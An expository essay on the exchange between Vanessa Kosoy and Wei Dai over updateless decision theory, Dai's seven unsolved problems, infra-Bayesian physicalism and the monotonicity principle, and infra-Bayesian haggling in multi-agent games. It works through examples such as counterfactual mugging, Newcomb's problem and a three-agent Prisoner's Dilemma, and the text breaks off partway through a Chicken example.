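# Vanessa Kosoy and Wei Dai on updateless decision theory and metaphilosophy

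## The two researchers and the theories they argue about

Vanessa Kosoy and Wei Dai work on the theory of rational choice with artificial intelligence in mind, and since 2023 they have publicly disagreed about how far mathematics can settle its open questions. Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Its central idea is that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, instead of choosing afresh after each observation. By 2023 Dai was no longer sure the idea was on the right track, and had turned to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and what makes reasoning about them good. Kosoy thinks the intuition behind UDT was largely correct and that her mathematical work on learning agents is making it precise.

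Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes Dai as a computer engineer well known in cryptography and cryptocurrency, with a long record in AI safety. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Daniel Filan introduced Kosoy as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had spent over 15 years in software engineering. Her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents and use it to find methods for making advanced AI pursue what people want.

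Dai and Kosoy's exchange spans three threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. At the start of September 2023, Dai asked in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* why so few people work on metaphilosophy. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, posted on 13 September, listed seven unsolved problems, and Kosoy replied that her programme bears on all of them. In late 2025, Dai used *Wei Dai's Shortform* to criticise the early AI safety field for treating decision theory as its most important open philosophical problem. Kosoy answered that the field needs one theory of agents that covers both values and decisions.

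### Updateless decision theory

The standard case for UDT is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009, five months before Dai's proposal. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices without error, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

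Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying only loses $100, because the $10,000 was in a branch that did not happen.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends refusing. The philosopher James Joyce, in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), gives the value of an act A as U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K). Each K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does, and P(K) is the probability the agent currently assigns to that account. An agent that has seen tails assigns all its probability to accounts in which paying costs $100 and brings nothing back. U(pay) is therefore −100 and U(refuse) is 0, so the agent refuses.

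Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) framed the question differently. It put the reader in the place of a decision algorithm that has its own source code S, together with a string X holding all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the resulting procedure. Before any input arrives, the algorithm considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

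EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the value of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to that history coming about if it implements f. It picks the mapping f* with the highest score. When input X finally arrives, it returns f*(X) without calculating anything further. In counterfactual mugging the mapping "if asked, pay" scores 4,950 and the mapping "if asked, refuse" scores 0, so the agent pays, and the sight of tails changes nothing.

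The two theories agree about the plan. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, a CDT agent that Omega consulted beforehand would see the value of agreeing to pay. It would bind itself to do so if it could. The theories disagree about whether an agent should need binding. This matters somewhat in practice for AI, because a machine that expects to depart from its own best plan has a reason to modify itself, which is risky.

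The drawback of this consistency is that a UDT agent's choices always depend on its prior, the weights it gives to hypotheses before it has any evidence, because it never revises them. If the prior gives heads a probability p, paying has an expected value of 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is positive whenever p exceeds about 0.0099. An agent that began with a 2% belief in heads would therefore pay the $100, no matter how certain it now is of tails. Dai and Kosoy later returned to the questions of where a prior comes from and whether one can be better than another.

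### Dai's seven problems

MIRI had presented functional decision theory, its own variant of UDT, as a clear advance. Dai thought in 2023 that this was the wrong pitch. In his view the UDT line of thinking had mainly shown that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised, and he listed what remained unsolved:

1. Indexical values, which refer to the holder's own place in the world (caring about this copy of me more than about other copies, for instance), do not survive an agent's reflection on itself, and UDT escapes the difficulty only by assuming agents without them, although humans seem to have them.
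2. Agents can gain by committing themselves before their rivals do, this race extends to who reasons to a conclusion first, and nobody knows how to build the obvious remedy, an agent that is updateless about its own calculations as well as its observations.
3. UDT turns the rival theories of anthropic reasoning, which concerns what to infer from one's own existence and position, into mere differences of preference, and it is unclear whether that is right or where such preferences would come from.
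4. If chance pairs up a population of mostly UDT-style agents and a few unidentifiable CDT agents for a single Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, the CDT agents come out ahead.
5. Game theory is in general more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, and so can treat the correlation between its choices and other agents' choices as a mathematical problem, but humans have no such access.
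7. Nobody has settled what "if I chose otherwise" should mean when the choice is a logical consequence of the agent's code, or whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions.

As far as Dai knew, none of these had a definitive solution and most were wide open. By then he had mostly stopped working on them.

Dai gives the reasons in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, which includes a short intellectual autobiography. At about 20 he took up probability theory because he thought Bayesian reasoning with a universal prior might solve the philosophy of science, but he ran into puzzles about copying and forgetting. At about 25 he moved to decision theory, since von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived probability from it and getting it right might be important for AI. That also proved too hard to finish. At about 35 he asked where decision theory comes from, and the answer seemed to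 be philosophers doing philosophy. Understanding what they do might also matter for AI, if future systems need to be philosophically competent. By 45 he reported that he had made little progress on his own and that almost no one else was working on the problem, though it looked to him as if "all roads lead to metaphilosophy".

In a sense, it is a record of retreats, each to a more general question after the previous one went unsolved. Kosoy draws a different conclusion from the same difficulties. She replied that the seven problems all reduce to two unfinished tasks in her own theory: understanding the monotonicity principle and completing infra-Bayesian haggling, her account of how several agents reach an outcome.

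### Infra-Bayesianism

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a set of exact hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything that might happen. Theorems guarantee that the agent's predictions will converge on what actually happens, but only if one of the hypotheses is true. Learning theorists call the case where none is true non-realizability. Any real agent is normally in this situation, because the world is more complicated than anything the agent can compute.

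Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with it. In their theory, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The agent judges each option by its worst expected value over the set.

Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of some event lies between 0.3 and 0.6. A bet that pays 1 if the event happens has a worst-case value of 0.3, so the agent prefers a sure 0.4. A Bayesian who settled on the midpoint, 0.45, would take the bet. The opposite bet, which pays 1 if the event does not happen, has a worst-case value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The separate values add up to 0.7, but the two bets together are worth 1 because one of them must pay. With any single probability, the separate values would add up to 1.

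The worst-case rule would make for a very timid agent if it had only one wide set to go on. In practice it has many hypotheses, each a set, with a prior over them. The value of a policy is the weighted sum of its worst cases:

V(π) = Σ ζᵢ · min E[U],

where ζᵢ is the prior weight of the i-th set and the minimum runs over the distributions in that set, given the policy π. With experience the agent can learn that a narrower set holds, and exploit it.

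Kosoy's stock example is an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is zero and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent could compute. A Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd bits, and they will be wrong. Kosoy warned Filan that the agent may then fail to learn even the regular half of the string, because Bayesian updating favours whichever hypothesis best fits the whole string. An infra-Bayesian agent can represent the hypothesis "the even bits are zero" as the set of all distributions with that property, which leaves the odd bits open. If the real world lies anywhere in the set, the agent does at least as well as it would in the set's worst case.

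Predictors are a special case of the same problem, which links the theory to UDT. In Newcomb's problem, Omega has put $1 million in a box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. An agent cannot hold a complete model of a being that holds a complete model of the agent, so Omega's world is never among its exact hypotheses. In an earlier interview with Filan, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism solves such problems, or at least a very large class of them, and that nobody had fully formalised UDT before it. But an agent that simply updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule abandons its earlier plans, much as a CDT agent does in counterfactual mugging. Kosoy and Appel had to replace sets of distributions with more general objects to make updating agree with planning in advance.

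In the 2023 thread she stated the claim more carefully, saying that the basic theory behaves like UDT in predictor problems an agent can learn about, but may differ from it in stranger cases, such as bargaining with worlds in which the agent never existed.

### Physicalism and the monotonicity principle

Everything so far assumes a clear boundary between agent and environment, with observations coming in and actions going out. Kosoy calls this the Cartesian picture, and she thinks it distorts an agent's sense of what is simple. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, every pixel goes black. That is a very simple event in terms of the robot's observations, so the robot has to take seriously the fairly simple hypothesis that physics changes when all the pixels go black. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis at once, because no law of nature depends on that particular camera.

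In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel have the agent describe the whole world, including itself, from the outside. A hypothesis becomes a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of computations. The agent then has to find itself in that world, which requires knowing which computations the world is running.

The bridge transform works this out with a counterfactual test. A world runs a program if the world would look different had the program's output been different. Marcus Ogren illustrates the idea with 7 × 9 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025). If the physical facts would be the same whether the answer were 16 or 42, nobody has worked it out, put it into a calculator or laid out objects in a 7 by 9 grid. To find out whether it will see a red room, an agent applies the test to its own source code with "red room" as the input. If the world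 would look different depending on which hand that program lifts, the program is running and the agent should expect to see red.

Whether a program is running can be a matter of degree. Imagine a program that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The distance between the two distributions is 0.7, and by Kosoy and Appel's result the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.3. This is only an upper bound, and the program may be running for certain, because a closer look at the world might always reveal finer detail that depends on it. The original bridge transform can therefore establish that a computation is running, but never that it is not.

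A physicalist agent's values depend only on which computations run and what they output. Combined with the worst-case rule, this implies the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can never count it as worse that more computations run. If the agent wanted some program not to run, it could never rule out that the program was running anyway. It would always assume this worst case, so the preference could not affect its choices. A selfish agent whose only possible experiences are a red room and a green room must therefore rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best, with each room alone somewhere in between. Having neither amounts to death, so no experience can be worse for this agent than death.

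People do not seem to be like that, since most of us can imagine lives, or whole worlds, that would be worse than nothing. In a later review of the 2021 article, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the formalism and said that every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

In April 2025, Ogren described a "conservative" bridge transform, crediting the mathematics to Kosoy. It starts only from the possibilities in which as little as possible is running. In the lamp example, it puts the chance that the program is running at 0.7, with no allowance for hidden detail. The transform removes the monotonicity principle. A hypothesis can now imply that a given program is not running, so an agent can have a reason to prevent a program from running. The drawback is that narrowing a hypothesis can introduce possibilities that the broader version excluded. For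 example, an agent in total ignorance is confident that physics and computation have no connection at all. Ogren also notes that physicalist agents still lack a learning theory, which Kosoy's programme needs to prove anything about their safety. The transform was not available in September 2023, when Kosoy's answers to Dai on copies, anthropic reasoning and source code all depended on how one handled monotonicity.

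## Kosoy's answers on copies, anthropic reasoning and source code

Dai and Kosoy agree that the seven problems lack finished solutions, but they disagree about what that means for UDT. Kosoy took Dai to be arguing that work on UDT had run into these problems, made no progress and apparently reached a dead end, so UDT might have been a wrong turn. Dai replied that this was a bit stronger than he would put it, "but basically yes". In the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalled that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to deal with anthropic reasoning, counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem and cooperation with a psychological twin all at once, and nobody knew then how long the remaining problems would stay open. He still knows of no other specific approach that seems better.

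Kosoy expected her two unfinished tasks to settle the whole list, and at first she rejected the phrase "wide open". When Dai stood by the phrase, she agreed that the problems were open but not that UDT was a wrong turn. She wrote that progress in her programme had only reinforced the idea that UDT is "morally" correct, meaning that the intuition behind it and its advice in many particular cases are largely justified, even if none of the old attempts to formalise it is right.

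Dai asked how Kosoy's work could possibly cover problems 1, 3, 4 and 6. Kosoy felt closest to solving problem 4, the game between UDT-style and CDT agents. Her answer to that problem relies on haggling, and her answers to the other three rely on infra-Bayesian physicalism. She did not go through problems 2, 5 and 7. Problems 2 and 5 concern dealings between several agents, so haggling would presumably cover them, but she did not explain how haggling or infra-Bayesian physicalism would settle problem 7, the meaning of "if I chose otherwise".

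### Copies that disagree

Problem 1 concerns people who care more about themselves than about their copies. Suppose a machine will copy you tonight, and tomorrow a coin toss will decide which of the two finds a button that pays the presser $10 and takes $100 from the other. Tonight you are equally likely to end up as either one, so a policy of pressing is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $100 = −$45, and you would rather nobody pressed. But tomorrow, whoever finds the button will press it if they care only about themselves. You would therefore want to change your copies' values before they exist, which is why Dai calls such values reflectively inconsistent. UDT avoids the conflict only because its utility function cannot refer to "me".

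Dai is unsure whether indexical values are philosophically justified and thinks they are probably irrelevant or undesirable in an AI. He suggests that humans' indexical values may explain why many people find some of UDT's advice bizarre.

Kosoy answered that physicalist agents can already be selfish in a sense, since *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes agents that care only about their own observations. When several copies of such an agent exist, however, they all value one another symmetrically. Kosoy did not think this ruled out the theory as a model of human values. She thought "it is always sensible to precommit to care about your copies", and that anyone who doesn't is to that extent irrational.

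Kosoy compared the failure to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people's preferences change as a reward gets closer. Suppose someone values an amount A due in t days at A/(1 + t). They value $100 in 30 days at 3.23 and $110 in 31 days at 3.44, so they plan to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they value $100 now at 100 and $110 tomorrow at only 55, so they take the $100. The earlier and later selves disagree about values, much as two copies in different rooms might. She accepts that both kinds of disagreement may be true of human psychology, but she expects rational agents to settle them by internal negotiation and become one coherent agent.

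This argument is good when addressed to a person about to be copied, but much weaker when addressed to a copy who has already found the button and does not care about the other copy. That copy would lose $10 by refraining and gain nothing it values. Telling it that it should have committed itself yesterday applies the updateless standard, and Dai is asking whether that standard binds people with indexical values. Negotiation does not obviously help, since the other copy has nothing to offer. Abram Demski, who works on formalising UDT, makes the same point about counterfactual mugging in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*: the branch that gains from the payment has nothing to give the branch that pays. Where copies can trade, the terms will depend on what each can offer, so they need not end up valuing each other equally.

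The comparison with discounting is also imperfect, because an earlier self acts first and can lock the money away, while two copies who exist at the same time have no such order. Dai had already granted that a planner would want to remove indexical values. Kosoy has explained why, but she has not shown that someone who holds them is making a mistake.

Another commenter proposed, as a compromise, that anyone unsure whether they are the original or a copy should serve the original's interests. The objection was that "original" may not always be well defined.

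### Three ways round monotonicity

Kosoy considered the monotonicity principle a much more serious obstacle than symmetry between copies. Under this principle, an agent can never count it as worse for more computations to run, so it cannot average over its copies. If one copy has a life worth 10 and a second copy with a life worth 2 starts running, the average falls to 6, and an averaging agent would count that as worse. Few people would share the values of the selfish agents in the 2021 theory, which care only about their best-off copy and give no weight to the misery of any other.

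She saw three possible solutions. One was to find a different bridge transform, the rule that determines which computations a world is running. She thought an alternative might well exist, because nobody had derived the original from axioms. It was just the only natural candidate that had met all her requirements.

Another was to admit that humans are not physicalist agents, and to model them as cartesian ones, with a boundary between themselves and the world. In a separate note Kosoy offers some historical support for this. People struggled for a long time to accept that they have no special place in the universe, and they are still confused about free will and quantum physics, which should not confuse a physicalist agent. But Kosoy also suspects, partly because of an argument Paul Christiano made in 2016, that cartesian agents always end up believing they are in some sort of simulation.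 They might then bargain with their simulators and come to behave like physicalists. She declined to speculate about what this would look like in humans.

The last solution was to accept the principle and all its consequences. Experiences worse than death would then either not matter or not exist. If they did not exist, people who seem to be having them would temporarily lack consciousness. Kosoy said she did not like this solution at all, but felt compelled to keep a "very skeptical" eye on it.

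| Way out | Copies (problem 1) | Anthropic reasoning (problem 3) | Source code (problem 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different bridge transform | Badly-off copies can count | Possibly a matter of preference again, unless the new rule limits preferences | People may have a kind of unconscious access, or the theory may allow for uncertainty about one's code |
| Humans as cartesian agents | Values can attach to one's own observations, free of monotonicity | Learned by observing which copy one is, or settled by simulators | No access needed |
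| Accepting monotonicity | Only the best-off copy matters | Whatever the original theory implies, however odd | As for a different bridge transform |

The first option has since become available. With the conservative bridge transform of April 2025, a selfish agent can weigh its copies in many different ways, as Ogren points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. Ogren also proves that mixtures and intersections of valid hypotheses are valid, and takes this as weak evidence that the concept is natural. There is still no list of axioms that only one transform satisfies, so a better transform may exist. Kosoy adds that the old restriction still applies to learning, though not to values: an agent can never confidently learn that a program is not running, which limits the guarantees anyone can prove.

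### Anthropic reasoning as preference

A small bet illustrates problem 3. A fair coin lands while you sleep. On heads one of you wakes up, and on tails two identical copies do. Each person who wakes may pay c dollars for a ticket that returns $1 if the coin landed tails. If you care about the total winnings of everyone who wakes, a policy of buying is worth

0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × 2(1 − c) = 1 − 1.5c,

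so you buy at any price below about 67 cents. If you care about the average, it is worth

0.5 × (−c) + 0.5 × (1 − c) = 0.5 − c,

and you stop at 50 cents. A bystander might say that the first buyer assigns tails a probability of two-thirds and the second a probability of one-half. For UDT there is no such disagreement about probability. The two buyers have the same prior and differ only in how they value copies.

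Dai knew of no good reason to think this treatment wrong, but he considered it incomplete because someone still has to show either which preferences about copies are right or that there is no fact of the matter. He observed that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones, and that "we don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems".

Kosoy replied that physicalist agents have perfectly well-defined behaviour in anthropic situations, and that the only "small" issue is how bizarre this behaviour is. How anthropic questions are settled depends on how that problem is avoided. In the cartesian version, an agent can learn the correct anthropic theory from experience, by observing which copy it turns out to be, though the laws of physics would not dictate the answer. If a new bridge transform allowed agents to have any preferences at all, she thought anthropic reasoning would again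 come down to preference. If it ruled some preferences out, it might settle the matter in a more palatable way than monotonicity had.

The conservative transform seems to support the first possibility, because it allows copies to be weighed in many ways, and that same freedom accounts for the difference between the two ticket buyers. If so, the result that made physicalism a more believable model of human values also removed its distinctive answer to problem 3, leaving the question about as unresolved as Dai had found it.

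### People without source code

Problem 6 affects physicalist agents as well as UDT agents, because both, unlike Cartesian agents, need access to their own source code. Kosoy suggested that people might have some unconscious access to their own, because they have an intuitive notion of what kind of mind would count as them. She also thought some version of the theory might let an agent be uncertain about its code.

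Elsewhere Kosoy has argued that the problem disappears once one separates two uses of the theory. When someone uses it to describe an agent from outside, only that person needs the code. When someone uses it as advice, they follow a certain procedure, which can obtain its own source code by quining, a standard trick for making a program reproduce its source. The person in effect runs a physicalist agent in their head, with their own prior and values.

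This meets the formal requirement but does not quite answer Dai's question of how humans should reason about correlations with other people. People follow a procedure imperfectly in their heads, and most of the people they deal with are not following it at all. Any correlation would have to come from similarities between brains, and someone who knows the procedure's text cannot tell from it how strong those similarities are.

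One reader of Dai's post thought the problem was overstated, because people reason this way all the time without any code, as when they urge each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did. People do reason this way, but it is hard to know how far such reasoning applies. Dai called it a "general hope" that agents with rather different source code would still be correlated enough to cooperate, and another commenter was not sure the hope was justified.

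### Where infra-Bayesian agents part from UDT

Kosoy's claim that UDT is morally correct depends partly on how often her agents do what UDT would do. She told AXRP (2021) that they do so on the standard puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, her agent can hold a hypothesis that rules out any world in which Omega's prediction is false. If the agent takes one box, the only world left is the one where that box contains $1 million. The approach has difficulty when Omega's behaviour depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises.

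Kosoy gives two examples in which a physicalist agent might depart from UDT. In one, you press button A or button B and then face Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the box only if you would take one box whichever button you pressed, and you may not randomise. A UDT agent takes one box and gets $1 million. A physicalist agent that intends to press A may regard the version of itself that presses B as "not really me", and so as unpredictable. By the worst-case rule, it should then assume that this other version takes both boxes and that Omega has left the box empty. It therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

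In the other example, you see a green or a red light, press A or B, and then face the boxes. Omega fills the box if you would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. But the light is always red. A UDT agent plans to take one box on green, which loses it no money because the light is never green, and takes both boxes on red for $1,001,000. A physicalist agent might take both boxes on either color. If it remembered seeing a light its hypothesis had ruled out, it would conclude that all its assumptions about the world needed revising, and would no longer trust the reasoning for taking one box.

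These cases are as unusual as those in the other departure Kosoy has acknowledged, which involve bargains with worlds that never contained the agent. But UDT would have earned more in the two box examples, so the difference is hard to count in her theory's favour.

The departure looks more like an improvement when it comes to learning. Demski imagines that Omega returns every week with the same counterfactual mugging, always based on the same coin toss. A UDT agent pays $100 every week forever, because the odds in its prior never change. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, and perhaps more so if Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin.

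Broad priors make this worse. Suppose an agent's prior gave a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on evidence. UDT might then refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth because of lizards that do not exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior will include many such lizards, and an agent that never updates cannot rule them out.

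Kosoy addressed this in a comment on Demski's article on 12 December 2025, which links to her working notes in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*. She agreed that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. She thinks an agent should be updateless about physics but should learn about logic. In her notes on physicalism, which she now calls formal computational realism, such an agent refuses to keep paying when Omega reuses one mathematical fact indefinitely, but pays when Omega uses a new one each time. If Omega uses a physical coin instead, the rule would seem to keep the agent paying. Kosoy believes her learning criterion implies something like the eventual learning that Demski wants, but she hasn't yet proved it.

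This also counts against the obvious remedy for problem 2, which is to make the agent fully updateless about its own calculations, though Kosoy had skipped that problem in 2023.

### Dai's scepticism

None of Kosoy's 2023 answers changed Dai's overall view. He said he did not understand her ideas in detail and had neither the time nor the inclination to study the mathematics. He relied on informal write-ups, reviews and critiques, and on a comment of hers that gave him the impression a full solution was still far away. He added that some people who had looked into the details seemed less optimistic than she was.

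He also gave a general reason: in his experience, an approach to a philosophical problem can seem close to a solution until new problems appear and the solution turns out to be much further away. He thought his distrust of new ideas had served him well on the whole, but admitted that it had once "backfired spectacularly", when Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, contacted him and he paid little attention.

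This is a reasonable way to decide how much to believe mathematics one has not checked. It does not identify a mistake in Kosoy's work, and it would apply equally to any new theory, including a correct one. Few others in the thread could check the work. When Dai asked another participant what he thought of Kosoy's decision theory, he said he did not fully understand it yet.

Only one part of Kosoy's 2023 sketch has clearly advanced since then, and both she and Dai could cite it in support of their views. Kosoy had hoped for a bridge transform without monotonicity, and Ogren published one 19 months later. But it came with a new oddity about ignorant agents and apparently reopened the question of anthropic preferences, which is roughly the pattern Dai had described.

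## The three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma and the choice of a prior

Problem 4 goes by the name 2TDT-1CDT, after timeless decision theory (TDT), a close relative of UDT. In its smallest form there are two updateless agents and one CDT agent. A random draw picks two of the three to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither learns whom it is facing. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, and that when only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Anyone drawn is equally likely to face either of the others, so the expected payoffs are:

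| Choices of the three agents | Each cooperator | Each defector |
|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 3 | – |
| Two cooperate, one defects | 1.5 | 5 |
| One cooperates, two defect | 0 | 3 |
| All defect | – | 1 |

The CDT agent defects, because its choice has no effect on the other player's and defecting gives it a higher payoff against either move. Each updateless agent knows that the other reasons the same way, so they will make the same choice. If they cooperate, each expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. If they defect, each gets 1. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent gets 5. If the CDT agent became updateless, it would cooperate too and get only 3.

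This matters to Dai because one of the main arguments for UDT was that other agents would want to adopt it. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem has a reason to rewrite itself to use UDT, but one that expects the three-agent game has a reason not to. Dai asked what basis there was, then, for calling UDT a clear advance. In a 2009 version of the game, you design the third player and the other two read its code before playing, so even someone who believes in UDT should submit a CDT agent.

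Several commenters on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* thought the puzzle was less serious than it looked. One said that you always profit when others think their choices are tied to yours and you know they are not. Another described the CDT agent's advantage as a kind of trick. Dai replied that nobody is being tricked, because everyone knows that the population includes a CDT agent and can hold accurate probabilities about their opponent.

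Another commenter argued that the game simply favours small groups over large ones. Dai answered that if the numbers are reversed, with two CDT agents and one updateless agent, everyone defects and gets 1, so being in the minority does not help the updateless agent. The commenter replied that the fair comparison was between two groups that can each coordinate internally, in which case the larger would cooperate and the smaller would defect.

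This diagnosis seems right. An updateless agent that knew its reasoning matched nobody else's would also defect against two cooperators and get 5. The advantage comes from being uncorrelated with the others. But Dai's difficulty remains, because adopting UDT would correlate the CDT agent with the other two.

### How haggling works

Kosoy's answer is to treat all the players as learning agents that bargain. She sketched the bargaining process in the 2023 thread. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which appeared by May 2024, describes it more fully. A scholar she was guiding at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote that account from one of her drafts.

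The game now repeats indefinitely. Each agent has a finite set of hypotheses about how the others behave, with prior weights, and follows this procedure:

1. Discard every hypothesis that experience has refuted.
2. Among the rest, find the hypotheses that promise the highest payoff.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its prior weight.
4. Play the best policy for that hypothesis until something refutes it, then start again.

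In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent therefore starts out assuming that the others will cooperate while it defects. When they all act on this assumption, each finds it false and moves on to a more modest one. An agent's "demand" is the payoff it would get if its current hypothesis were true. A demand can fall only so far, because every agent also has the hypothesis that anything might happen, which no observation can refute. Under that hypothesis, the agent plays for its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee whatever the others do. In this game, that payoff is 1, which an agent can guarantee by always defecting.

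Agents that have become modest enough to agree still need to coordinate. The post handles this with "password" hypotheses, under which the others will cooperate for as long as the agent does, once it has played a particular sequence of moves. Each agent tries one password after another. If all of them happen to finish at the same moment, each sees the cooperation it expected, so its hypothesis isn't refuted and cooperation continues.

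With three or more players, some may settle before the rest. A group can form once its members can guarantee all their demands, whatever the outsiders do. It then locks its strategy, and the remaining agents keep lowering their demands until another group among them can do the same.

Kosoy described three possible outcomes of Dai's game without giving numbers, but the payoffs above can illustrate them. If the three agents lower their demands from 5 at the same pace, no group can guarantee its members what they demand until the demands reach 3. At that point, all three can get 3 by cooperating.

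Suppose two agents fall quickly and in step while the third stays close to 5. When the first two reach 1.5, they can guarantee that payoff by both cooperating, even if the third always defects. They commit to cooperating, and the third defects and gets 5.

If all three agents move on very different timescales, the fastest lowers its demand to 1 before the others are ready to compromise, and secures that payoff by defecting forever. The next fastest faces one permanent defector and one agent that still demands too much, so it also lowers its demand to 1 and defects. The slowest then gets 1 as well.

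In an intermediate case, the slow agent has come down to 4 by the time the fast pair reach 2.25. The three can meet these demands exactly by alternating between rounds in which everyone cooperates and rounds in which only the slow agent defects, since (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25. In general, if the slow agent demands s, between 3 and 5, the pair settle at d = 3 − 0.75(s − 3). The more slowly an agent lowers its demand, the more it gets, provided the other two lower theirs together.

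With only two players, stubbornness is riskier. If one agent has already fallen to 1, the other must have come down to about 4.33 for a deal to be possible. Otherwise, both will probably defect.

### Kosoy's correction and what has been proved

Kosoy first said that haggling would lead agents to Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. When Dai asked her to work through the three-agent case in detail, she found that some of her earlier claims were wrong. She apologised for being "overeager to share something half-baked" and set out a weaker version of the result.

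Every agent still gets at least its maximin payoff. If only one outcome is efficient, as when two hunters can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone, the agents reach it. Two agents also reach an efficient outcome if they take about the same time to lower their demands from highest to lowest. Without that similarity, one may end up playing for its maximin payoff while the other makes its best response, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect. Kosoy did not find this very surprising, because the original argument for cooperating with another agent relied on that agent being similar to you.

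With more than two players, even identical agents in a symmetric game can miss an efficient outcome. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* gives a simple asymmetric example. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), they get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they each get 2 and Charlie gets nothing. With any other combination, everyone gets nothing. All three start by asking for 3 and lower their requests together. When they reach 2, Alice and Bob can make a deal without Charlie, so the haggling stops at (2, 2, 0), although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for everyone.

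In another example, three players each name a partner. If two name each other, they get 5/12 each and the third gets nothing; otherwise everyone gets 1/3. Hagglers keep trying for the 5/12 until some pair gets it. A player equally likely to end up in any position then expects 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18, which is less than the 1/3 each could have had if no pair had formed.

The post proves one result about a single learner. If the other players' behaviour satisfies some hypothesis in the agent's set, a sufficiently patient agent earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The claims that several hagglers will reach efficient outcomes are conjectures supported by informal arguments. In a later review, printed with *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, Kosoy wrote more bluntly that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". She considered the idea potentially important, but said that she was hardly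 impartial and that it was too early to judge. She did not know whether games with more than two players always have an efficient outcome at which haggling could stop.

Kosoy also pointed to similar work on "aspiration-based" learning, in which agents change their actions when their payoffs fall short of what they have come to expect. Some of that work has firmer results. *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (2011) describes an earlier algorithm in which two players each repeat a series of actions for a fixed interval, then keep it if it did well compared with their past average and change it otherwise. If the intervals are long enough, their payoffs almost surely end up close to the efficient ones. Haggling is more ambitious because it is meant to arise from a general theory of learning and to work between agents with different priors.

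Two of the post's assumptions limit how much haggling helps with Dai's problem. One is that no mistake is permanent, which fails if an opponent cooperates until you defect once and then defects forever. A haggler starts by defecting, so it would never get the payoff of 3 per round that it could have got from this opponent by cooperating from the start.

The other assumption matters more because hagglers need many rounds with the same partners to learn which demands will work, and Dai's agents play only once, against someone they cannot identify. The post lists a game with new opponents each round as a future direction that "requires some new idea", because a cooperative outcome can no longer lock in. Even in that game, players would see their opponents' internal state at the start of each round, which Dai's agents cannot do. Kosoy hopes to cover single games by letting agents haggle in "logical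 time", over successive stages of reasoning instead of successive rounds, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

### Chicken against a rock

Haggling gives different results for different priors, and Kosoy argued that no theory could avoid this. Her example was Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. Suppose a driver gets 5 for going straight if the other swerves, 1 for swerving if the other goes straight, and 0 if they crash. A driver following any sensible theory swerves when the other "driver" is a rock that always goes straight.

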